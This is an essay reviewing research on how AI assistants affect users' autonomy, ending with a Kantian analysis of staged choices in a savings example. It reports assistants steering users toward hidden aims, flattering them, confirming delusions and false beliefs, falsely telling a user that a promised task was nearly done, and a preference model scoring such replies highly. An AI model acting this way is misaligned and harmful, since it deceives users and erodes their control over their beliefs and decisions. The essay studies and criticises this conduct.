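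People who had been warned about the promotion in advance reacted to the debriefing as strongly as people who had not (−5.0 points). If ignorance of the sponsorship had been the main problem, their decline should have been smaller. Salvi and colleagues think people learned more from the debriefing than from the labels, because it presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. The word "manipulation" alone may have put some people off, which would also help explain why people given only neutral descriptions became less keen on their books. Late disclosure also caused some ill feeling in the experiments on defaults.

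More detailed disclosure looks more promising. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat interface that points out manipulation during the conversation. It marks messages that contain a manipulative tactic, explains what the tactic might do to the reader and what hidden incentive it serves, and tracks both over the conversation. In an experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an assistant pursuing a harmful hidden aim, and some of them had the interface. Those with the interface moved 78 per cent less towards the belief the assistant was promoting. They also thought the advice more biased and the assistant less ethical and less reliable.

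This worked much better than the "Sponsored" labels, perhaps because the interface explains what the assistant is doing in each message, whereas a label describes only the product. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Smith and colleagues measured what people believed, while the bookselling experiment measured what they chose. People are also likely to report that they resisted an assistant after an interface has repeatedly told them that the assistant is manipulating them. Such reports don't show whether they would make better decisions a week later.

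The researchers first tested a prototype with 12 people. Describing what the marks on the messages added, one participant recalled already having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". So people can sense pressure from an assistant without being able to identify it, which a question about bias might miss and a question about feeling pressured might pick up. Several of the 12 also found the first assistant's steering so obvious that they hardly needed the interface, so the researchers made the assistant subtler for the main experiment.

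The interface would be harder to provide outside a laboratory. Smith and colleagues knew their assistant's aim because they had given it one. A person who uses a commercial assistant depends on the company, or on somebody who can inspect the assistant's instructions, to find out whether it has such an aim. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative assistant, so the results cannot show how people would treat an honest one that the interface had flagged by mistake. Smith and colleagues caution that poorly calibrated warnings could make people distrust AI in general.

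### An agent that sometimes asks permission

The assistants described so far advise people and leave the final choice to them. Agents are assistants that also act, for example by sending messages or making bookings, so their users can lose control over the outcome as well as over what influences their choice. Designers must decide how often an agent should ask for permission. Asking more often gives users more actual control, and one might expect them to feel more in control too.

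Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, found that this is not always so. They had 450 people use an agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of a family holiday with two relatives. Scripted programs played the colleagues and relatives. Beforehand, participants gave real information about themselves, including things they would not want colleagues or relatives to know, such as a doctor's appointment or a debt.

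Zhang and colleagues varied the agent's independence, which they call its autonomy (not to be confused with the user's). Some people had to approve or edit every message before the agent sent it. Others could only watch. For a third group, the agent sent messages by itself but asked for approval whenever a separate program detected private information in one. The researchers also varied how much personal information the agent had: everything the person had supplied, only what she was willing to share, or nothing.

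Afterwards, participants rated four statements about how much control they had over their personal information, from 1 to 5. Those whose agent stopped only when it detected a risk gave ratings 0.48 higher (interval 0.09 to 0.84) than those who had approved every message. They also trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy, but they had less actual control because the agent sent most of its messages without asking them.

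The result applies only to agents that knew people's secrets, and in this experiment those agents always put at least one secret in a message. When the agent had no secrets to reveal, people who approved every message were the most likely to feel in control, at 86 per cent. People who could only watch while the agent revealed their secrets were the least likely to, at 42 per cent. So people were often right about their control, and were mistaken mainly when approving every message meant seeing their own private details in the drafts.

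Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people out and undermine their sense of control. That is a reasonable worry about an agent someone uses all day, but each agent in this experiment sent only five messages. Another possibility is that an agent that stops at the right moment seems to understand what its user cares about, so she credits it with protecting her. An agent that routinely asks her to approve a draft mentioning her debt, along with four harmless ones, does not seem to be on her side, even though she can delete the sentence about the debt.

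The researchers also report that the agent that stopped only for risks helped people notice disclosures. Among people whose agent knew their secrets, 68 per cent of those with this agent realised that a message contained sensitive information, compared with 62 per cent of those who approved everything and 58 per cent of those who only watched. Each group had 50 people, so the first two figures differ by only three people (34 and 31), which could easily be chance.

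Slightly more people removed private details when they approved every message than when the agent stopped for risks. With the agent that stopped for risks, 34 of 50 people noticed a disclosure, and 28 of them removed at least one private detail. When approving every message, 31 of 50 noticed one, and 30 of them removed a detail. The difference is too small to show that either arrangement works better, but there is no sign that the people who felt more in control were better protected.

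The agent's detector also missed about one disclosure in six, according to the researchers' check of all 2,250 messages from the experiment. People who approved every message could still catch a disclosure that the detector had missed, but the agent that stopped only for risks sent the message without stopping. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analysis without anyone who had experienced an error. However, they had already replaced 11 people using the agent that stopped only for risks, because its detector had missed a disclosure and never given them a correct warning. They did this so that everyone in this group would experience at least one real handover of control. This is sensible for testing how a handover affects people's feelings, but it leaves out the users for whom the arrangement had failed completely.

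The designer of such an agent chooses which decisions are important enough to ask the user about. Zhang and colleagues chose decisions involving privacy, and their questions about control were also about privacy. But in the family chat, a relative asked whether everyone could stretch the budget for a more expensive flat. An agent answering for its user would have stopped to ask her only if the detector found something private in the reply. Her answers about control over her personal information would not have shown whether she minded how much the agent had agreed to spend.

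## Records and interviews from real use of AI assistants

In the experiments on books and financial decisions, the researchers decided what the assistant would try to achieve, and each person talked to it only once. Ordinary users bring their own problems, may come back for months, and usually talk to an assistant that nobody has told to steer them. Companies' records of these conversations show what people wrote but rarely how free they felt. Interviewers can ask about that, but they can seldom check whether people were as free as they felt.

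In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for signs that talking to the assistant could leave people less in charge of what they believed, valued and did.

### Disempowerment within a situation

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant disempowers her if it leads her to believe that the forest is scrubland, presses her into ranking the economy above nature without her noticing, or drafts a public comment for her that misstates her position.

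The word "situational" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner can count as empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values within it, so the definition leaves out who set his options. The resident whose council has already signed the contract does count as disempowered, because he has a false belief about what his form will do. The autonomy questionnaires do not detect his case. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. This is close to self-determination theory's idea of willingness, but it adds the requirement that the willing person has the facts right.

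Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values. If a woman asks Claude for a break-up message and sends it unchanged, the message may say exactly what she wanted, or something she would never have said. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the opportunity a conversation creates for disempowerment. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who both controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. The visit always creates some potential for disempowerment, but it harms the patient only if the doctor acts against what she considers her interests.

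Each conversation was rated from none to severe on three kinds of distortion potential. Reality distortion potential is high when the assistant confirms delusions or makes things up. Value judgement distortion potential is high when the user keeps asking the assistant to settle moral questions for her, and action distortion potential is high when she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. The ratings for judgements and actions depend largely on how much the user delegates, so someone who delegates gladly and for good reasons can also get high ratings.

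### How often it happens

A small Claude model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233. Of the three kinds, reality distortion potential was most often severe, in 0.076 per cent of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

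These averages are a poor guide to conversations on personal matters such as marriage. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, and the study used the company's models to rate conversations with its own product. A model may overlook a fault in replies that it would have written itself. To check the ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations on seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating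 except "severe".

Anthropic would presumably prefer low rates, but the paper also includes findings that reflect badly on its product. The researchers published their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the analysis on their own records, but outsiders cannot recheck the conversations. The rates may also be quite different for other assistants.

### Approval and regret

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to a separate set of 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were positive. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds.

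Timing may explain part of the difference. Approval rose from roughly 75 per cent at the start of the period to about 84 per cent at the end, and flagged conversations became more common over the same months. If flagged conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onwards, that alone would put their approval about one percentage point above the average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, but they do not report a comparison within each month. Users also chose whether to rate a reply, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different one.

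The evidence of regret comes from conversations in which users indicated that the harm had already happened. In about 0.018 per cent of the December conversations, roughly 270, users had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the separate set of rated interactions, users gave such conversations much lower approval than average.

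Some of this regret may be about the result rather than the message. A man whose girlfriend leaves him after reading a message he sent may disown it even if it said what he meant. But Sharma and colleagues' figures are probably a lower limit, as they say, since someone who regrets a message the next morning has little reason to tell the assistant.

In another 0.048 per cent of the December conversations, or roughly 720, users had adopted false beliefs. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them and had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, and rated conversations of this kind had higher approval than average. So ratings may fall only when people recognise that something has gone wrong, regardless of the harm.

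### What a preference model rewards

People's approval can affect more than the conversation they are in, because companies use people's preferences to train assistants. A common method is to build a preference model, a program that learns from people's judgements to score possible replies, and then train the assistant to give high-scoring replies more often. If people like being told what to do, this training could make the assistant more likely to tell them.

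Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard Anthropic preference model favours disempowering replies. They used 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge which were disempowering. The preference model then picked the best reply from larger and larger samples. If it favoured disempowering replies, their share among the winners should have grown with the sample size. The share changed little, so the model did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

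One of their examples shows how hard such replies are to judge. A tired user who has not eaten by one o'clock and has a report due at five asks the assistant to just decide what to do. One reply tells the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own body and work best, and asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model gave the first reply a much higher score (0.838 against −0.139), and only the first counted as disempowering.

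This user does not appear to have lost anything by getting a direct answer to a direct question about lunch. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that the judging model sometimes judged replies with identical advice differently only because one of them added something like "but you know best". A company that trained an assistant on this model's judgments could end up with one that adds the phrase and steers people exactly as before. In the same way, a considerate manner can raise the scores of teachers and doctors on the questionnaires about them.

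### Gains that users describe

In interviews, people who use assistants every day often describe feeling empowered. Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people aged 18 to 65 in New York, Berlin and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (July 2026). Most of the participants mainly used ChatGPT. Between April and July 2025, they recorded short video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. The researchers later interviewed 12 of them again. Google funded the study and employed four of its nine authors.

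The most common experience was a stronger sense of personal agency, which Beacock and colleagues define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. They sorted these gains in agency into five dimensions. The names in the table are pseudonyms.

| Dimension | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete tasks | Liam fixed a door after ChatGPT recognised a part from his photo. |
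| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar used an assistant to structure his thinking about philosophy. |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela used one to see a situation clearly when she was angry. |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy had one analyse interviewers' personalities from their LinkedIn profiles. |
| Structural | Find their way through institutions | Koh learned enough about autism to judge the clinicians helping his son. |

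Most people reported gains in more than one dimension, though structural gains were the least common. All five kinds are gains in capability, so they are closer to what self-determination theory calls competence than to autonomy. A person can feel much more capable while an assistant increasingly influences what she does with her abilities.

Some of these gains were probably real increases in control. Liam's door works, and Koh can ask questions he could not have asked before. Other claims are much harder to check. Rhonda, a business owner in New York, felt that AI had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80 per cent. She also described a chatbot that promised to build an investor presentation, repeatedly confirmed that it was nearly finished, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using AI. This may be sensible if AI helps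 her more often than it fails, but it suggests that one serious failure does little to weaken the feeling of being more capable.

Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be greater confidence without new skills or material benefits. They had no comparison group, and they recruited current daily users, so they would have missed most people who had felt weaker and stopped using chatbots. People whose lives were unpredictable or chaotic reported the largest gains. Someone who starts relying on a chatbot at the worst point in her life will often be doing better a year later anyway, and may credit the chatbot.

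Several people also worried about losing abilities. Travis, who valued AI's help with data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. Lila got stuck revising work emails because she assumed ChatGPT always wrote better than she could. Interviews can record these worries alongside the gains, but they cannot measure whether someone's arithmetic or writing has got worse.

Interviews and transcripts can lead researchers to describe the same event in opposite ways. Angela credited her assistant with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. In Sharma and colleagues' records, one pattern of severe value judgement distortion potential is Claude labelling users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them. A conversation like Angela's could therefore count as increased agency in one study and potential disempowerment in the other.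 She may well have been right about her partner, but neither the researchers nor the assistant had heard his side.

### Noticing the influence and accepting it

People who approve of a reply may not have noticed that it was influencing them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked people what they thought once they had noticed. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 written scenarios, each with a neutral reply from an assistant and a reply that contained something manipulative, such as excessive flattery, unrequested product recommendations or a false claim to be a licensed counsellor. Participants said whether either reply felt manipulative and which one they preferred.

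Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons, and in 57 of those 310 (18.4 per cent) they still preferred the manipulative reply. The figure of 310 is uncertain, because the paper also reports that people recognised an average of about 7.5 manipulations out of 11, which would make about 255. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained what to look for. Even if all 57 cases were among the 255, the share would be 22 per cent, so people usually rejected manipulation when they recognised it.

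Ten of the 57 cases involved an assistant that summarised a paywalled article without saying where it got the text. People who preferred that reply wanted the article, so their preference doesn't show that they wanted to be steered. Flattery is a better test, and 8 of the 25 people who recognised it still preferred the flattering reply. One participant described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Only 1 of 31 preferred the reply that promoted products.

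People who know about an influence and still welcome it nearly meet the standard of philosophers who define autonomy by endorsement. Their approval is also more informative than a thumbs-up because they had read an alternative reply, whereas a person using a real assistant normally sees only one. One participant felt warmed by a reply that praised a user for stopping their medication. After reading the cautious version, the participant wondered "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" and felt deceived.

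But the participants were judging conversations they had not had, and the interviewers asked them about manipulation before asking which reply they preferred. Someone lonely late at night may want flattery much more than a student paid $20 to assess it.

### Two readings of approval

Sharma and colleagues leave open two explanations for the high ratings of flagged conversations. People may approve of being agreed with or told what to do when they rate a conversation on the spot, but change their minds once they see the results. Or they may have a lasting wish to defer. If they would change their minds, a company that trains its assistant on these ratings is working against its users. If they do want to defer, an assistant that keeps handing decisions back to them is ignoring what they want, supposedly for the sake of their autonomy.

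There is some evidence for both explanations. The regret over messages suggests short-sightedness, as does the finding that most of Shi and colleagues' participants rejected manipulation after seeing the alternative. The second explanation better fits the minority who kept their preference and the people in Freundt and colleagues' experiment who would pay to have somebody else choose. Each explanation may be true of different people, in which case average approval cannot show which is right.

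People may also approve of flagged conversations simply because the advice in them is good. To rule this out, researchers could randomly give users the same advice either as a plain verdict or with help in weighing it up, then ask for ratings straight away and again a month later. Suppose 85 per cent approved of the verdict at first and 80 per cent approved of the help. If approval a month later had fallen to 65 per cent for the verdict and 75 per cent for the help, the early preference for verdicts would look short-sighted. If it had fallen to 80 and 75 per cent, users would still prefer the verdict.

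A rating after a month would partly depend on luck, because good advice can turn out badly, so it would help to ask people in advance, when they have no urgent problem, what kind of reply they want and whether they understand the risks of relying on an assistant. If someone asks for verdicts beforehand and is still glad of them afterwards, that would be strong evidence that she wants to defer. If she asks for help in deciding but rates verdicts highest when she is upset, the company should be wary of training on those ratings.

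Sharma and colleagues could not make any of these comparisons because they could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. They recommend interviews, randomised trials and records that cover several conversations. Even these would not be enough for users who have taken up false beliefs. If an assistant convinced a man that his neighbours were spying on him, he would probably approve of the conversation as much a month later as he did on the day, so researchers would have to check the claim and tell him what they found before asking him again.

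## Whether an assistant that stages a choice can respect the person

Better surveys could show whether people still approve of an assistant's advice a month later, when they know the facts. Kant's ethical test is how someone treats a person, and it depends much less on how she feels about it. A company whose assistant stages choices might do well in every survey and still wrong its users.

An assistant may not be able to respect or wrong anybody, because Kant's requirement applies to beings who act on principles. A respectful assistant is best understood as one whose makers respect the people who use it. This holds even if nobody planned the staging. If a company told its engineers only to raise ratings, and the assistant they built staged choices as a result, the company would be answerable for accepting any method that raised them.

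### What Kant requires

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant illustrates his formula of humanity, the rule that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means, with the example of a lying promise. A man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this treatment, and so cannot share the borrower's purpose either. He adds that humanity could survive if people neither harmed nor helped each other, but that treating one another fully as ends also requires them to try to advance other people's purposes as far as they can.

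Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes "cannot possibly" literally. The lender can't agree to a false promise without knowing that it is false, even if she wouldn't mind losing the money or had meant to give it to the borrower. If she knows and hands over the money anyway, she is making a gift or pretending to be fooled, not accepting a false promise. Korsgaard concludes that people can agree to something only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. Under her test of possible consent, you are using someone merely as a means if what you are trying to do could no longer be what was really happening if she knew about it and could stop you. The test depends on whether she had a chance to refuse, regardless of whether she would have.

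Good results don't excuse a deception. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who goes door to door pretending to conduct a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. The people he picks end up richer, but she still calls his method "tricky and underhanded". A householder who would gladly have told him the truth never got to decide whether to help him with his real purpose. Korsgaard also explains that Kant found lying so horrifying because a liar uses another person's reason as a tool. He works out which false belief will lead her to the decision he wants, then lets her reason from it.

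Onora O'Neill reached a similar view of deception and coercion in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985). According to a 2006 summary of the article on the blog Ethics Summarily, she rejects three common ideas of what it takes to treat someone as a person. The first is a warm, personal manner, because a salesman can be impersonal without using anyone and a seducer can be charming while using someone. The second is actual consent, because people may agree to a proposal without seeing the part that matters morally. The third is what a fully rational person would agree to, because that standard could justify coercing people in the name of the more rational selves they ought to be.

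Her objections to manner and to actual consent also apply to some of the evidence on autonomy. Questionnaires on autonomy support largely measure how considerate a teacher or doctor is, and a thumbs-up is a kind of actual consent from someone who may not know what influenced them.

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant describes a ruler who treats his subjects as a kind father treats small children and decides for them how they ought to be happy. He calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", however kind the ruler is. According to Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, he contrasts this ruler with one who treats citizens as independent people who can decide how to be happy. A savings assistant can't coerce anyone, so the argument applies to it only by analogy. The analogy is closest when an assistant's makers decide what someone will get and let her believe that she decided it. Like Kant's subjects,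 she depends on someone else's judgement of what is good for her, but she doesn't know it.

In the same essay, Kant proposes that a law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse when asked. A proportional war tax passes this test, and a tax that exempts some estate owners but not others of the same class fails. Kant meant the test for laws, which bind everybody and can't wait until everybody agrees. An assistant deals with one person at a time and can ask her, so the test doesn't justify a company putting customers into a good savings plan without asking, on the grounds that they could have agreed to it.

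Philosophers have raised serious objections to the possible-consent reading of Kant. A passer-by who resuscitates an unconscious man does nothing wrong, though the man can't consent, and neither does a police officer who arrests a burglar, though the burglar can't avoid arrest by refusing it. As Samuel Kahn explains, Japa Pallikkathayil objects that the reading rules out every action that depends on force or deception, and Kant himself thought force was sometimes permissible. So an action isn't wrong just because consent to it is impossible. The objection does less to defend a company that deceives its customers. The passer-by can't ask the unconscious man, and the officer's authority doesn't depend on the burglar's agreement, but the company can ask its customer and has no authority over her money except what she gives it.

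### Five ways to help someone choose a savings plan

Nadia can save £200 a month for the next 20 years, and she asks a savings company's assistant to help her pick a plan. The company could have built the assistant to help her in any of five ways.

1. **Staged menu.** The assistant offers three plans called Steady, Balanced and Growth. Whichever she picks, she gets the same cheap and sensible fund. The company does this because it believes that people who think they chose a plan keep paying in for longer.
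2. **Missing plan.** The assistant offers three plans that really differ, but withholds a cheaper one that she would have preferred.
3. **Ticked plan.** The assistant shows every plan the company has, with one already ticked, and doesn't mention the tick.
4. **Open recommendation.** The assistant recommends one plan, gives its reasons and lists what it left out.
5. **Delegated decision.** Nadia says that she has no interest in funds and asks the assistant to decide.

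For each version, the table lists the answers to the three questions about control and a predicted score for felt autonomy on the five-point scale that Wachner and colleagues used. The scores are guesses because nobody has run this experiment. Felt autonomy averaged 3.83 when people answered the request for a longer questionnaire, so about 3.8 seems reasonable whenever Nadia notices nothing wrong.

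| Version | Who set the options? | What moved the selection? | Does it decide what happens? | Predicted felt autonomy | Kantian verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged menu | The company, which left one real option | Nadia's judgement of false descriptions | No | 3.8 | Fails |
| Missing plan | The company, which hid one | Nadia's judgement of the plans she saw | Yes, among those three | 3.8 | Fails, because the list works only if she doesn't know |
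| Ticked plan | The company, which hid none of its plans | Partly the tick | Yes | 3.5 to 3.8 | Passes only if the tick is honest advice |
| Open recommendation | The company, which says what it left out | Reasons that she can question | Yes | 3.8 | Passes if the reasons are the real ones |
| Delegated decision | The company, with her permission | The assistant's assessment | Yes, because she asked for it, and she can reverse it | 3.3 | Passes while she can take the decision back |

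The staged menu fails for the same reason as the lying promise. If Nadia knew that all three were names for the same fund, she couldn't choose between them. She could only accept the fund or go elsewhere, and nobody gave her that decision. The company may point out that she wanted a good plan and got one, but the philanthropist could say much the same about the people he helped.

Nadia might have agreed to the trick in advance by telling the company to do whatever would keep her saving. Korsgaard considers this possibility and distinguishes agreeing to stay uninformed from agreeing to be deceived. A patient can ask her doctor not to tell her if she is dying, even if she later asks, but then she can't be certain that the doctor's answer is true. Similarly, if Nadia had authorised tricks, she would have reason to doubt every menu, and staged menus might no longer motivate her.

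*Respectful Lying* (2016) criticizes both *Between Consenting Adults* and Korsgaard's essay, and defends the view that some lies to innocent and competent people respect their autonomy. A surprise party is a plausible example. A woman's friend lies to her about the plans for Friday, but he knows what she enjoys and will tell her the truth within hours. Even if this lie is respectful, the company's lie is very different, because the company doesn't know whether Nadia would want it to trick her and never intends to tell her.

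The missing plan could do her more harm than the staged menu. Suppose that every plan grows by 5 per cent a year before charges, that the hidden one charges 0.2 per cent a year and that the one she picks charges 1.2 per cent. After 20 years she would have about £71,700 instead of £80,300, a loss of roughly £8,600. She compared the three plans without pressure and the company carried out her decision, so someone would find the problem only by asking who set the options.

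The company can reply that somebody always has to set the options. It may have 400 funds, and a list of them all would help nobody. If Nadia searched for herself, she would depend on some website's ranking. If leaving things out were disrespectful, all advice would be too, including a good friend's. The company is right about this, and Kant's requirement to advance other people's purposes even favours a short list. O'Neill writes in *Between consenting adults* (1990) that someone can avoid using a person and still fail to treat her as one. If the company sent Nadia 400 descriptions, it wouldn't be using her, but it would be doing very little for her.

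Korsgaard's test distinguishes a short list from a hidden plan. If Nadia learned that the company had cut 400 funds to three to save her an evening's reading, the list would still help her. If she learned that the company had dropped the cheap fund so that she would buy a more expensive one, she would ask for the cheap fund and the plan would fail. A harder case is an assistant that leaves out other companies' products. Most shops do this and their customers know it, but Nadia may not realise that the assistant she has asked for help is selling to her. The company could largely solve this problem by telling her that the assistant covers only the company's own funds.

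The pre-ticked plan is the hardest to judge. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, illustrates the usual view with the example of a friend's retirement savings. On this view, working through the sums with her treats her as a thinking person, while changing the default on her form bypasses her thinking.

Neil Levy rejects this view in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He argues that a default is an implicit recommendation, because people generally set it to the option they think best and others understand this. Following a recommendation is rational, especially for someone who is tired or knows little about the subject. Levy discusses a study in which 54 per cent of lung specialists would have ordered a scan for a patient. When the researchers told other specialists that someone had already ordered the scan, only 29 per cent cancelled it. The researchers attributed this to a bias, but Levy points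 out that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

Levy also denies that reasoning has to be slow and conscious. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably helps people deliberate better. Quick responses to recommendations probably qualify, because people would have done badly without them. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replies to a critic and concedes at most that nudges meant to make people more receptive to evidence may threaten autonomy in some circumstances. He is not particularly concerned about this, and he thinks refusing to nudge is the greater threat because it leaves people without good reasons for acting.

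If Levy is right, the company told Nadia something by ticking a plan, and what it told her can be true or false. The tick is an honest recommendation if the company thinks the plan is best for someone in her position. But if the company ticked the plan because it earns the most money, Nadia mistakes a sales tactic for advice. Levy accepts that nudges can subvert autonomy by giving people bad reasons, and compares such nudges to lies. His argument therefore makes defaults subject to the rule against deception, which still allows many good ones.

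Someone can engage a person's reasoning without respecting her. The lender in Kant's example of the false promise reasoned well when she concluded from the promise that she would get her money back. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well when others nudge them, and sees a distinct danger in this, because a designer can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's ends.

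Korsgaard's Kantian test rules out actions that work only because the other person doesn't know about them. Defaults don't always depend on ignorance, since the default in Michaelsen and colleagues' experiment on green appliances still worked on people who had understood a notice about it. De Marco and Douglas also argue, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, that people can resist a nudge that isn't transparent. Nadia, for example, can untick the box without knowing why the company ticked it. An undisclosed tick that reflects honest advice therefore seems to pass the test. The company would fail if it ticked the box in the hope that she would never look, since she can't agree to something she hasn't noticed.

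A ticked default might also lower her score. With three insurance plans, the default in the Crete experiment lowered students' ratings of how much the choice came from themselves by the equivalent of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. If a third of the statements she rated were about this and her other ratings didn't change, her average would fall by about 0.24, to roughly 3.6. So she might rate an honest default lower than the staged menu.

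With the open recommendation, the assistant might tell Nadia that it favours a share fund because she won't need the money for 20 years and the charges are low. It would add that the fund could lose a third of its value in a bad year, and that it has left out cash accounts and other companies' funds. If she expects to need the money in five years to look after her mother, she can see from the stated reason that the recommendation is wrong for her and correct the assistant, which she couldn't have done from a ticked box alone.

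But an assistant can give true reasons and still choose them for their effect, as a bookselling assistant might when it links a sponsored book to a reader's own tastes. Korsgaard says that tidying up a story, or emphasising parts of it, to be sure of the reaction one wants also fails to treat people as reasoning beings. She concedes in a note that every argument has to be presented somehow, and that it may be impossible to do this without any emphasis or style. A reasonable standard is whether the company could tell Nadia why the assistant emphasised what it did. It could tell her that the assistant stressed charges because they matter a great deal over 20 years, but it could hardly tell her that the assistant stressed poverty because people of her age are easily frightened by talk of it.

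When Nadia delegates the decision, she does not choose the fund, and she would probably report less autonomy. If she gave 4 to two statements about acting willingly, and 2 and 3 to two statements about the choice expressing who she is, her average would be 3.25. This is the lowest of the five scores, but the Kantian has little to object to, because Nadia knows who is deciding, asked for this arrangement, and can move her money next week. She is like a patient who leaves the details of an operation to a surgeon.

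Kant might still worry about Nadia. In his essay on enlightenment, he mocks people who let a book, a pastor and a physician do their thinking for them. He blames their laziness and cowardice, but also the guardians who encourage them to regard independence as dangerous. Nadia is hardly lazy or cowardly if she hands over one dull decision to leave time for other ones. The company might be acting like one of those guardians, though, if its assistant kept suggesting that she couldn't make such decisions. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant also argues that nobody can give up all his rights by contract, because he would lose the right to make contracts. So the company should make it easy for her to take the decision back, but it needn't refuse to decide for her. Some people would pay to have somebody else choose, and it would be paternalistic to insist that they choose for themselves.

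### From felt autonomy to respect

The savings example allows a more exact statement of the argument against relying on felt autonomy.

1. The evidence from self-determination research mostly shows that people do better when they feel autonomous.
2. Someone can produce this feeling in people without giving them actual control.
3. So an arrangement can satisfy most of this evidence without giving people actual control.
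4. An arrangement that works only because people don't know how it works fails to respect them.
5. Some of the arrangements described in 3, such as the staged menu, work only in this way.
6. So an arrangement can satisfy this evidence and still fail to respect people.

The conclusion needs only one clear case, so it leaves open whether most people who feel autonomous are also treated with respect. It also doesn't equate respect with control, since the delegated decision gives the person less control over the selection than the ticked plan does and is easier to defend.

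Premise 1 is the most open to challenge from the evidence. In the Whitehall II study, personnel managers' ratings of job control predicted heart disease, and those ratings weren't reports of a feeling. If actual control protects people's health in its own right, the company would have a health reason to offer Nadia real options instead of a staged menu. But evidence about health still wouldn't be evidence about respect, because a company could improve people's health by deceiving them. Ryan and Deci could also object that someone who is unaware of her situation isn't autonomous in their sense, but premise 1 is about what researchers have measured.

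Premise 2 is well supported for single choices, such as the one about the longer questionnaire. It is weaker for repeated choices, because people may notice that choosing makes no difference, as the students with the blasters perhaps did. Nadia's situation suits a company that wants to stage a choice, because she picks a plan once, waits 20 years and never sees how the other two would have done. Pensions, insurance and surgery are similar, so staging may last longest where the stakes are high and the choices rare.

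Sarah Buss's *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005) raises a difficulty for premise 4. Buss argues that manipulation need not bypass or undermine a person's autonomy, though people often explain what is wrong with it that way. Everyone acts on beliefs and feelings that other people helped to produce, and many of those beliefs are false. Nadia read three descriptions, worked out which suited her and acted on her conclusion. If a printing error had given one fund three names, she would have governed herself just as well as if the names had been accurate. It's hard to see why the same false belief should destroy her autonomy when the company caused it on purpose. Buss also discusses seduction, and few people would want a love life in which everyone relied on argument alone.

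This seems right about autonomy, and a Kantian should probably concede it, but the concession does little to weaken premise 4. In Korsgaard's account, a liar needs the other person's reason to work properly, or it wouldn't lead her to the decision he wants. The printing error and the staged menu leave Nadia equally able to govern herself, but only with the staged menu did somebody use that ability for a purpose he hid from her. As Buss's title suggests, valuing people's autonomy and respecting them as persons may be two different things, and premise 4 is about respect.

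Buss's argument is a useful warning against stretching Premise 4 to cover every influence that isn't an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but leaves open whether everything between those two is manipulation. Premise 4 doesn't condemn influences such as a friendly voice or a pleasant office, which may make Nadia more inclined to save without depending on her ignorance. She can notice either and still like it.

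### If wellbeing is what matters

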